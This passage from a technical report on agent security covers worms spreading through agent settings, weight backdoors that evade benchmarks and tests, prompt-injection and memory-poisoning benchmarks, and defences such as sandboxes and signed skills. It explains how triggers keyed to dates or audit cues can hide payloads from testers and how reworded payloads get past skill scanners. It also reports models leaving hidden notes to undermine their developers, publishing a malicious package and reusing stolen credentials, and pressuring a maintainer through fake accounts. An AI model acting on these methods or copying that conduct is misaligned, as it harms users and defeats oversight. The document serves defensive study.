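B' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
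\rho(B') = \frac{0.47 + \sqrt{0.0849}}{2} \approx 0.381
$$

At that rate, each round produces less than 40% as many new cases as the one before, and after five rounds the number of new cases is below 1% of the starting number.

The defender doesn't have to do this much to stop the growth. When *a* and *d* are both below 1, the traffic between the groups pushes ρ above 1 exactly when

$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d)
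$$

Before the controls, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. Lowering *b* from 0.40 to just under 0.25 brings the left side below the right if everything else stays the same. Matsuoka treats each entry as the product of how often two agents are in contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that the attack arrives, works and persists. Reducing any one of these factors by 40% on the route from networked to isolated agents would therefore be enough.

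The calculation applies only to the early stage of an outbreak, when compromised agents act independently and most other agents are still clean. It also leaves out compromised releases and mass messages, which reach agents without spreading from one to another. Only the inequality carries over to real systems, where a defender can use it to see which connection to weaken first.

### Spreading in a working agent framework

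*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how an attack spread between agents on an isolated network running OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework. The study covered five models, three delivery methods and three payloads, with 50 trials of each combination (2,250 in total). A trial counted as a success only if the attack wrote itself into the agent's settings, ran after a restart and passed itself on.

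Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials overall, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Those delivered through malicious skills succeeded most often, at 82%. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, which raised success rates substantially for some models. With Kimi-K2.5, only 22% of first attempts succeeded.

In a separate set of 90 trials, the researchers restarted each compromised agent five times. The planted text was still in the settings in all 90 trials. The agents ran the payload after 78% to 90% of the restarts, depending on how the attack arrived. In tests of spreading from agent to agent, with a limit of five transfers, the chains averaged 3.0 to 4.8 transfers.

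An agent that refuses to run the payload can still pass it on. Kimi-K2.5 accepted the change to its settings in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%. In Matsuoka's terms, such an agent keeps the rule but lacks permission to act, and it can become dangerous if it later gets more permissions or passes the rule to an agent that already has them.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also project how an outbreak might grow among 40,000 agents. For agents running Minimax-M2.5, they multiply the 84% success rate by five contacts to estimate that each compromised agent would compromise 4.2 others per round. Because the number of contacts is assumed and the projection treats all agents as equally well connected, it gives little idea of how a real outbreak would develop. In the experiment, OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but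 none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

### What has happened so far

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, and no case in which a dormant implant reached many agents and then caused destruction on that scale. The first finding is only weak evidence that released models are clean, because current scanners miss many kinds of backdoor. Matsuoka lists large-scale screening of public models among the measurements researchers still need to make.

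Parts of the chain have occurred separately. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build system had an access token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

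Matsuoka reports that the instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the instruction from running, and AWS replaced the release with version 1.85.0. The attacker had managed the hard part, getting the instruction into a trusted release, and another attacker might not make the same mistake. AWS describes no trigger for the instruction, so this was not a dormant implant in the full sense.

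In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud altered the settings of coding agents. It spreads through packages, the shared pieces of code that programmers install in their own projects. A wave on 11 May compromised more than 170 packages and changed the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code (Walton, 2026, *Mini Shai Hulud*). A second wave on 19 May hit about 323 packages (Carlsen-Phelan, *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*). Each time a developer started Claude Code in an infected project or opened the project in VS Code, the new settings ran a program that steals credentials. The program also changed the settings of other projects it found on the machine.

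This is an environment implant in the harness, triggered by the start of a normal working session. Neither deleting the original package nor replacing the model would undo the changed settings. But the model plays no part in the attack, because the harness runs the command itself, like any other startup command, and the malware spreads as ordinary code.

Other worms have used the same approach. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes one called Miasma, which put the same loader into seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Microsoft found another variant of Mini Shai-Hulud in more than 400 packages.

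Two earlier incidents in Matsuoka's review show other parts of such an attack. In August 2025, malware in packages for Nx, a tool for building software, tried to make coding agents already installed on the victim's machine search for sensitive files. The agents themselves were clean, and the malware only gave them a task. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 packages. It was designed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. The worm therefore combined self-copying with a conditional destructive payload, although it involved no language model.

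On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the tampered copy gathered information about the machine and tried to open a hidden connection to it. This was conventional malware that used a coding agent's name to get installed.

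A case published a week earlier is closer to a planted trigger. The security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder, written to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. The file does nothing unless an agent reads it and follows its instructions. The Amazon Q attack and part of the Nx attack also relied on an agent following written instructions.

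### Who might plant a trigger

**Outsiders** can publish web text, skills and packages, and they carried out the attacks on Amazon Q and the package registries. An outsider who steals the right credential gets an insider's reach, as the Amazon Q attacker did with one access token. So far, outsiders have mostly chosen ordinary code over learned backdoors, which makes sense because code runs reliably and they can test it before release.

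**Insiders** include a developer's own staff, contractors who supply training data, and anyone who publishes a modified model. *BadAgent* and *Chain-of-Trigger* assume an attacker of this kind who controls training. Matsuoka notes that the original developer has the most opportunity.

An insider might plant a trigger for a supposedly controlled purpose, expecting to be the only one who can use it. Matsuoka argues that this is a mistake because every copy of the model has the same trigger, which somebody may leak or work out.

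AI systems could also plant triggers. An agent that writes notes, skills or code for later agents already has the access needed to plant one in their environment, and an agent that prepares training data could in principle plant a backdoor in a model's weights. Three episodes bear on whether an AI system would do this.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early snapshot of the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo Research, the outside group that tested the snapshot, thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

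The second episode occurred during a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. As Matsuoka recounts it, the evaluation's fictional instructions named a software package that didn't exist, and the model created and published a malicious package with that name. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the connection open. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. On one of them, a security company's scanner, the package stole credentials that the model then used to gain further access. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test.

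In the third, a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

No AI system in these episodes planted a rule that stayed dormant and later changed another agent's behavior, and none of the episodes involved poisoned training data. The notes come closest in purpose, since the model addressed them to its successors. The package did the most damage, but it acted as soon as a machine ran it, and the model was pursuing a task its evaluators had set.

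## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

A test before deployment can miss a weight backdoor and an environment implant for different reasons. The backdoor is already in the model during testing, but testers see the payload only if they happen to supply the trigger. An environment implant may not exist yet, because an attacker can write the web page or email after the test ends. In that case, testers can measure only how readily the agent follows planted text in general.

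### Why benchmark scores don't help

Hu and colleagues tested their models on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and the unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. After post-training, they compared the agents' shell commands with reference answers. The agents poisoned with declarations got the first token right in 67.2% of cases and the whole command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. Nobody could identify the backdoored model from these scores. The benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, so there is no reason for the backdoor to affect the answers.

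The agents that uploaded credentials once the system date reached 2026 looked just as normal. Pallakonda and colleagues ran them on 18 benchmarks. Average scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above. These versions lost 6 to 8 points on one test of tool use, but so did a version fine-tuned only on clean data. The 4-billion-parameter versions averaged about 6 points below the original, which a customer might easily attribute to specialisation. They were much better than the original at the job they were trained for. The 4-billion-parameter agent made the right tool call in 88.0% of ordinary conversations, compared with 57.3% for the original model and 87.7% for the version fine-tuned only on clean data.

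Even the person who trains a model may not be able to tell from the usual measurements how reliably its backdoor fires. In one set of four training runs that differed only in random seed, the final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers run an agent on *n* independent requests and never see a payload. If the true chance of a payload per request is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

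$$
(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%
$$

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03% on requests like the ones they tried. That is useful to know, although 0.03% of 10 million requests is still 3,000 failures. The bigger problem is the phrase "like the ones they tried", because the rate is a product:

$$
p = q \times r
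$$

Here *q* is the share of requests that contain the trigger, and *r* is the chance that the agent carries out the payload when the trigger is present. If no test request contains the trigger, *q* is zero and the test gives no upper bound on *r*.

Random guessing won't make *q* much larger than zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Ten thousand guesses would cover one in 10²¹ of them. Even at a billion guesses a second, covering them all would take more than 300 million years. A backdoor that responds to a single token of its trigger is far easier to find, since trying every token in turn may be enough. However, an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

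Testers can easily find an ordinary trigger if their test environment contains it. Hu and colleagues' 4B agent produced the download command in 50.9% of single attempts at setup requests that mentioned an "anthropic" path. A tester who tried ten different requests of that kind would have a 99.9% chance of seeing the command. On machines without such paths, a tester could run a million requests and never see it. The rare-string trigger worked in only 1.8% of attempts, so even a tester who knew the string would need about 165 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload.

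Badly made backdoors also fire without their trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues gave each of six poisoned agents 1,000 requests dated before the trigger date, with the model set to always pick its most likely next token. Each agent ran the upload between zero and six times. For five of the six, testing 10,000 ordinary requests would probably reveal at least a dozen uploads, but only if someone checked the tool calls, because the agents' replies never mentioned the uploads.

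How often a backdoor fires without its trigger depends heavily on the balance of clean and poisoned examples in the attacker's training data. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker can measure this rate before publishing a model, so behavioural tests are better at catching careless attackers than careful ones.

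### Triggers that testers cannot yet present

Testers can easily fake a date. Pallakonda and colleagues put the year in the system message, so a tester in 2025 could have changed it to 2026 and seen the upload. Trying each of the next fifty years takes a few hundred requests.

Triggers that respond to news are harder to test for. In 2024, Price and colleagues built backdoors that responded to headlines from after the model's training cutoff, according to Pallakonda and colleagues. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for triggers, includes a similar model that produces a hostile sentence when a prompt refers to events after a set date. The benchmark uses headlines from 2023 to represent the future.

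Testers can use real headlines from the months between the training cutoff and the test. They can also invent some, but a model may not react to an invented event as it would to a real one. If the trigger is an event that nobody has foreseen, testers can't present it until it happens. A pass in March is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to the news in October. Testers can partly make up for this by repeating the test with current headlines while the model is in use.

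A short test can miss the payload even when it includes the right trigger. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a design in which the model misbehaves only some time after the trigger appears, so a tester who checked only the next answer would record a pass. The design requires changes to the model's structure, so an attacker who can only post text on the web can't use it, and anyone inspecting the model's files could look for those changes. The same paper mentions other backdoors that reappear only after further fine-tuning, so a customer who fine-tunes a model can't rely on tests of the version they downloaded.

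### Testing against content that nobody has written yet

To test how an agent handles planted content, testers write their own attacks and measure how often they succeed. Many of these tests follow the pattern of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), which originally had 97 tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo works. The agent has simulated tools in one of four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel-booking service, or a team chat. It receives a normal request, such as summarising unread emails. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction, perhaps to send the user's calendar to an outside server. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether it sent the calendar.

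AgentDojo also gives the attacker's tasks to the agent as ordinary user requests. This helps testers tell whether an agent resists the attacks or is unable to do the tasks. If an agent completes 20% of the malicious tasks when they come from injected text, but only 25% when they come from its own user, the low rate under attack is weak evidence of resistance.

An agent that ignores every instruction it reads in a document could get a perfect security score, but it could not follow a setup guide. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. It also includes longer tasks that need replanning.

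A test covers only the routes through which it delivers attacks. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same malicious text either at the end of a tool's output, where most benchmarks put it, or at the end of the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attack in 8.8% of tests with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

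Moving the text from tool outputs to tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9%. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a ranking based on tool outputs was almost useless for predicting which model was safer against poisoned descriptions. However, most models did not have a large hidden weakness. Testing both places raised the highest measured rate by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, and the average increase of 9.1 points came largely from two models.

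Sakib and colleagues also found that a model's weaker side was fairly stable across settings. Predicting it in one setting from the other three was correct in 76.9% of cases. An evaluator without time to test every combination could use a small pilot test to decide where to concentrate further testing.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a *static* test, every model gets the same attack text, fixed in advance. Such tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but developers can train their models against published attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks they used were relatively simple. In an *adaptive* test, a person or program observes what the agent does and revises the text. GPT-5.5 rarely saved false notes from a crude text but nearly always did from an optimised one, so a static score can be very misleading because it measures only the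 risk from an attacker who doesn't revise the text.

Developers now often include adaptive results in the system cards they publish with new models. The table gives figures from 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and for the coding test of Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported the other Opus 4.8 result and the Opus 5 figures in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and TechRepublic reported the GPT-5.6 figures in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

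| Model | Setting | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | One attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
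| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over attempts | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

Apart from the results after up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, these rates are well below the 37.5% average for injected tool outputs measured by Sakib and colleagues, who used a different test and a mix of older and smaller models. Resistance seems to be improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

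The same card reports that, in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A good injection score covers only part of the risk from stored content, because a planted note that looks like the user's own wish may get past a model's resistance to injection, and the model's remaining defence is then to refuse.

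The zero for Opus 5 is a strong result, but it comes from 129 scenarios. If each counts as one test, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for scenarios like these. Opus 4.8's 7.03% in coding, compared with 0% for the older Opus 4.6, doesn't mean the newer model is weaker, since the two tests may have used attackers of different strength.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the choice of model. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have a 78.6% chance of at least one success after about eight attempts. Reaching that figure took 200 attempts, so the attack must succeed quickly in some scenarios and only after many attempts in others. An average over all scenarios therefore understates the risk in the ones an attacker would choose.

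A low failure rate on direct attacks can also understate how often a model fails on planted content, which is an indirect attack. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times higher. As TechRepublic points out, neither rate is the probability of a breach at a company that uses the model.

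### A fleet that reads ten million pages a day

Suppose a company's agents read 10 million web pages a day. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly one affected page in every 100,000, and closed models obeyed 0.6% of the injections they were given. If the agents read a random selection of pages, the expected number of obeyed injections is

$$
10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.006 = 0.6 \text{ per day}
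$$

The fleet meets about 100 affected pages a day and obeys the injection on about 0.6% of them, or roughly once every two days. That rate comes from five successes in 800 trials, so with sampling error alone, the actual frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about one every five days to three every two days. The uncertainty is larger still because the trials used the same 100 injections several times each.

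The way the harness prepares pages could change the number of injections obeyed more than chance does. On plain text, every group of models except the small open ones obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of trials. A fleet that strips pages to plain text might therefore obey two or three injections a day.

Most of these would do little harm. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were meant to extract secrets. At that rate, the fleet would encounter one about every 12 days and follow one about every five years. This estimate is very rough, since part of the collection came from targeted searches. The average also gives equal weight to each distinct injection in the trials, while a few templates dominate the web. One request for random numbers appears on 2,722 of the 11,722 affected pages. If a model follows that template, the fleet will follow many more injections than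 the average suggests.

The daily count could also vary widely around 100, because the affected pages in Common Crawl were on only 285 hosts. A fleet of agents might encounter almost none for weeks and then thousands in an afternoon when a task sends it to one of those sites.

The estimate does not hold for a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses the numbers being multiplied. Someone who knows which support queue or repository the agents read can raise the chance that an agent encounters the text from one in 100,000 to nearly one. They can also cloak the page and keep improving the text on a public version of the model. The 0.6% comes from tests of summarising without tools, so an agent with credentials may behave differently. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each read one planted document, and the text works 3% of the time, close to the indirect rates for GPT-5.6. About 300 copies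 would obey it on the first day. Since all the copies share a model and read the same words, the actual number could also be close to zero or close to 10,000.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements depend on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in use, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that makes it behave differently. The triggers in ContextBench include a system log showing that the model is being audited, and some of its models deliberately answer science questions wrongly when their trigger appears. To hide a payload, an attacker could reverse the rule, so that the payload is active by default and any sign of an audit switches it off. A test that showed such a sign would then miss the payload, however many requests it included.

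Models can also recognise tests without a planted trigger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before its answer, about how that answer will be graded or rewarded. In a September update on the limits of its alignment tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh that result together with the evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

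That caution matters more for planted triggers, because someone may have tried to ensure that the tests found nothing. Reading the chain of thought reveals that a model has recognised a test only if the model writes this down. A backdoor stored as a simple association between an audit log and normal behaviour may leave no trace in the chain of thought.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by taking requests from real work logs and replacing obviously fake names, addresses and files with realistic ones. They can also run the same task with and without signs of an audit. If the agent acts differently, the testers have found a problem even if they don't know its cause. Monitoring the agent's actions in real use is a further check that doesn't depend on a convincing test.

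### What evaluators should test and report

Evaluators should test the complete system the company will use. Matsuoka notes that a trigger can depend on the connected tools and permissions, so passing a test in a chat window doesn't show that the same model is safe in another harness. The test should use the real tools, page formats, memory design and permissions, with harmless copies of the data and accounts. A copy of the company's directory structure is particularly valuable, because something ordinary in it may be a trigger that no outsider would think to try.

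At least some tests should run over several sessions, with the attack text in one and a related request in a later one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions far more often when they passed through memory, so a single-session test would have missed most of the problem. Evaluators should place attacks in tool descriptions as well as tool outputs, and judge whether an attack succeeded by the agent's actions rather than its reply.

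Behaviour alone is not enough to assess a model for weight backdoors. Evaluators also need the weights, to run scanners and probes, and the model's lineage: the base model, every adapter or merge since then, and the source of the fine-tuning data. The weight audit that Pallakonda and colleagues propose, for example, requires the base model and the training recipe. Matsuoka argues that evaluators should judge each exact set of files by its history and behaviour, and that the country a model comes from is not evidence either way. Customers of a closed model usually can't get the weights or lineage, so they should ask the vendor which checks it has done and at which stages of training.

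The company also needs to repeat its tests after release. Fine-tuning or adding a new model, adapter, tool, memory store or permission can invalidate an old result. Even if the company changes nothing, attackers keep finding better wording and new events keep appearing in the news. A fixed set of tests can show whether the system has got worse, but the company also needs to run new adaptive attacks to learn whether its defences still work against current methods.

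A test report that gives only "passed" or a single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs. For a weight backdoor, a useful report might state that the agent took no unauthorised action in 10,000 requests from the company's logs, with every tool call checked, which puts the rate below 0.03% on similar requests. It should also list the dates, paths, names and headlines that the evaluators tried as triggers. For planted content, the report should give the attack's success rate for each route into the agent, the number of attempts allowed, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

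A test report should state that the result doesn't cover triggers outside the tested list, a different harness, or text that attackers write later. A company that gives an agent access to its backups because the agent passed a test is relying on the agent to behave safely in cases the test couldn't cover.

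## Keeping training data and agent environments clean

Cleaning training data can stop a model from learning a backdoor, but it doesn't protect an agent from implants in the pages it reads after training. Controls on what an agent reads and remembers stop these environment implants but don't remove a backdoor already in the weights. Limits on what the agent may do help against both, because either kind of implant has to make the agent act.

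### Before training

A developer can keep a provenance record for each training document, listing its URL, the date of the crawl, and the programs that extracted and filtered it. If somebody finds a poisoned document, the developer can use these records to look for others from the same source and work out which models trained on them. The records don't show whether a document is true. An attacker can make the search harder by spreading poisoned documents over many unrelated sites.

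A fixed snapshot protects a corpus from changes after collection. The developer saves one copy, records a hash of each file, and checks the hashes before every training run. This stops attacks that swap files later. For example, someone could buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of image URLs and replace the images. A snapshot doesn't help if the text was already poisoned when the crawler arrived, for example with a false changelog entry, because a valid hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was saved.

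Graf and colleagues suggest further measures against planted comments but did not test them. One is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page, which current filters don't do. An extraction program could drop comments or filter them more strictly. Dropping them would block planted comments wherever the program recognised the comment system, but it would also remove useful corrections and answers. Dropping comments wouldn't catch the same text in an article on the attacker's own site, where the declarations that Hu and colleagues wrote would fit just as well.

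Developers could also compare a page across crawls and flag new user-submitted text. An old article that gains a comment about a file path and a download command would stand out. But most new comments are genuine, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely. A page that appears for the first time has no earlier version to compare, and an attacker can avoid being flagged by posting the poison before the crawl used as the baseline.

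Another option is to give less weight to pages that let people post without an account, for instance by including only a share *w* of them in the corpus. If each planted comment had an inclusion probability *p* before this step, an attacker who needs *k* documents has to try

$$
N = \frac{k}{p\,w}
$$

pages. With *k* = 250 and *p* = 0.13%, keeping one such page in ten raises *N* from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This works even if the poison looks like ordinary prose, because nobody has to recognise it. But an attacker can avoid the lower weight by creating accounts or publishing on a site of their own. The measure is also hard to afford in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect an attacker to fill a larger share of the corpus with the same effort.

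Hu and colleagues explain why screening the text itself is difficult. The poison is a tiny part of the corpus, and their declarations contain no chat markers that a filter could match. When the trigger is an ordinary file path, there isn't even a rare string to search for. They conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that checking an agent's actions is the more practical defence. The corpus measures also don't protect against a publisher who alters finished weights.

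### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares planted instructions with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from other text in this way.

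The NCSC post therefore recommends safeguards outside the model. One rule, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. If a company wouldn't let a stranger delete files, an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either. The rule works no matter how the attacker words the email, and it protects against false facts as well as instructions.

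An agent often has to use text from outside sources. Matsuoka describes CaMeL, a system that allows this by separating the plan from the data. The user's request determines the steps, and text the agent reads later can supply values for those steps but can't add steps. The system also controls where each value may go. With this protection, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The protection doesn't account for all of the failures, since an unprotected agent also fails some tasks.

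A planted value can still do harm. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the account number. The separation is also weak against a weight backdoor whose trigger is in the user's request, because the compromised model may write the malicious step into the plan. The separation should help more when the trigger is in a page that the agent opens later.

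Simpler defences tell the model to ignore planted instructions or try to filter them out. David C thinks that marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Matsuoka cites tests by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports on many of them had put attack success near zero.

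### Memory with a recorded source

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the prompt on assistants that save their own notes. The first is a *plain instruction* not to form memories from instructions in outside content. The second is an *optimised instruction*, which a program produces by repeatedly rewriting the plain one to resist attacks. The third, *marking*, puts tags around outside content and adds a strict reminder. The fourth combines marking with the plain instruction.

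The table shows how often the assistant saved the false note when the attacker's goal concerned conversation. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for an attack the researchers optimised against the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Marking | Marking and plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
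| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
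| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

No defence worked on every model. The plain instruction was enough for Gemini but almost useless for GPT-5.5. The optimised instruction looked very effective until the attack was adapted to it, which raised the success rate on Kimi from 6.2% to 64.6%. (For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives the adapted rate as 21.8%, not 25.2%.) A company that tested all four defences and picked the best for its model could keep the success rates of both attacks below 4%, except on DeepSeek. But the adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, so a persistent attacker could achieve higher rates than these.

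The instructions seem to reduce usefulness only slightly, at least in simple cases. With either the plain or the optimised instruction, all the models still reliably saved what a user directly asked them to remember. But a strict rule may stop the assistant from saving something that a user wants it to remember from a shared document.

These tests also leave out assistants that use a separate program to save notes. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this program runs later, when the planted text is already in the conversation, so a check at the moment of saving has to be built into that program.

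Matsuoka puts the defence in the harness, so it doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack. The harness records each note's origin, author and trust level, and which other notes it came from. Notes made from outside text may state facts, but may not set procedures or grant permission. Low-trust notes expire. Before any consequential action that relies on a note, the harness checks again that the action is authorised.

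For the false note about where to upload exported files, the harness could check the record of where the address came from, find that it was a web page, and ask the user before sending anything. This would stop the attack at the last step, even though the note was saved and retrieved. The record has to survive every summary, because a claim merged into the assistant's own notes could otherwise look like something the user said. The user also has to read the question. Matsuoka gives no measured success rate for these rules, and they don't affect a backdoor in the model's weights.

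### Signed skills and settings

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a harness loads only signed skills and settings, and the agent can't sign files itself, a planted message can't rewrite the agent's startup instructions. This would have prevented the kind of change that Mini Shai-Hulud made to coding agents' settings, provided the malware couldn't access the signing key or turn off the check.

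Tool descriptions need the same protection. Matsuoka describes a "rug pull", in which a tool's publisher shows a harmless description when the user approves the tool and changes it afterwards. The harness can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved description and asking the user to approve the tool again if the description changes.

A signature doesn't show that a file is safe. The malicious instruction in Amazon Q Developer was part of an official release, so the publisher's signature would have covered it. Somebody still has to check the content, and automatic checks are easy to get around if they only match patterns. In the AgentWorm study, Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on Hermes Agent, a framework that scans skills with more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but versions the researchers rewrote passed without any warnings. The rewritten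 attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for malicious skills on OpenClaw. Part of that drop came from Hermes loading the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it.

### Isolated workspaces and narrow permissions

Zhang and colleagues also compared written warnings with limits that OpenClaw itself enforces, using four models.

| Defence | Settings changed | Payload ran | Attack passed on | All three |
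|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Only a few read-only commands, or none | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Warnings were much less effective. General advice to be careful reduced the rate of full success from 65% to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning, which told the agent never to change its own files because of a message, web page or skill, reduced it to 37%. Attacks through skills still succeeded half the time. Warnings usually failed because the model read the warning and the planted rule in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the one with more concrete steps.

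Restricting commands also gives a zero in the last column, but that zero is misleading. The agent changes its settings through a separate file-writing tool, so the planted rule survived and spread almost as often as before.

The sandbox runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container, and any changes to the settings disappear when the container does. The researchers ran only five trials per model for each combination of delivery method and payload, but the small sample matters less than usual because the result follows from the design. They did not measure what a hijacked agent could do before its session ended. An agent with a password and a network connection inside its sandbox can still send the password to somebody.

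An agent's permissions matter too. Matsuoka's example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make the assistant retrieve an organisation's private data and put it in a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers. Because the attack needed both access to private data and a way to send it out, Matsuoka recommends that no single agent run should have unrestricted use of both.

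Isolation and narrow permissions also limit what a backdoor in the model's weights can do. The model may still produce the command to download and run a script, but a harness that blocks unknown addresses won't fetch the script. Hu and colleagues recommend such limits particularly for ordinary triggers.

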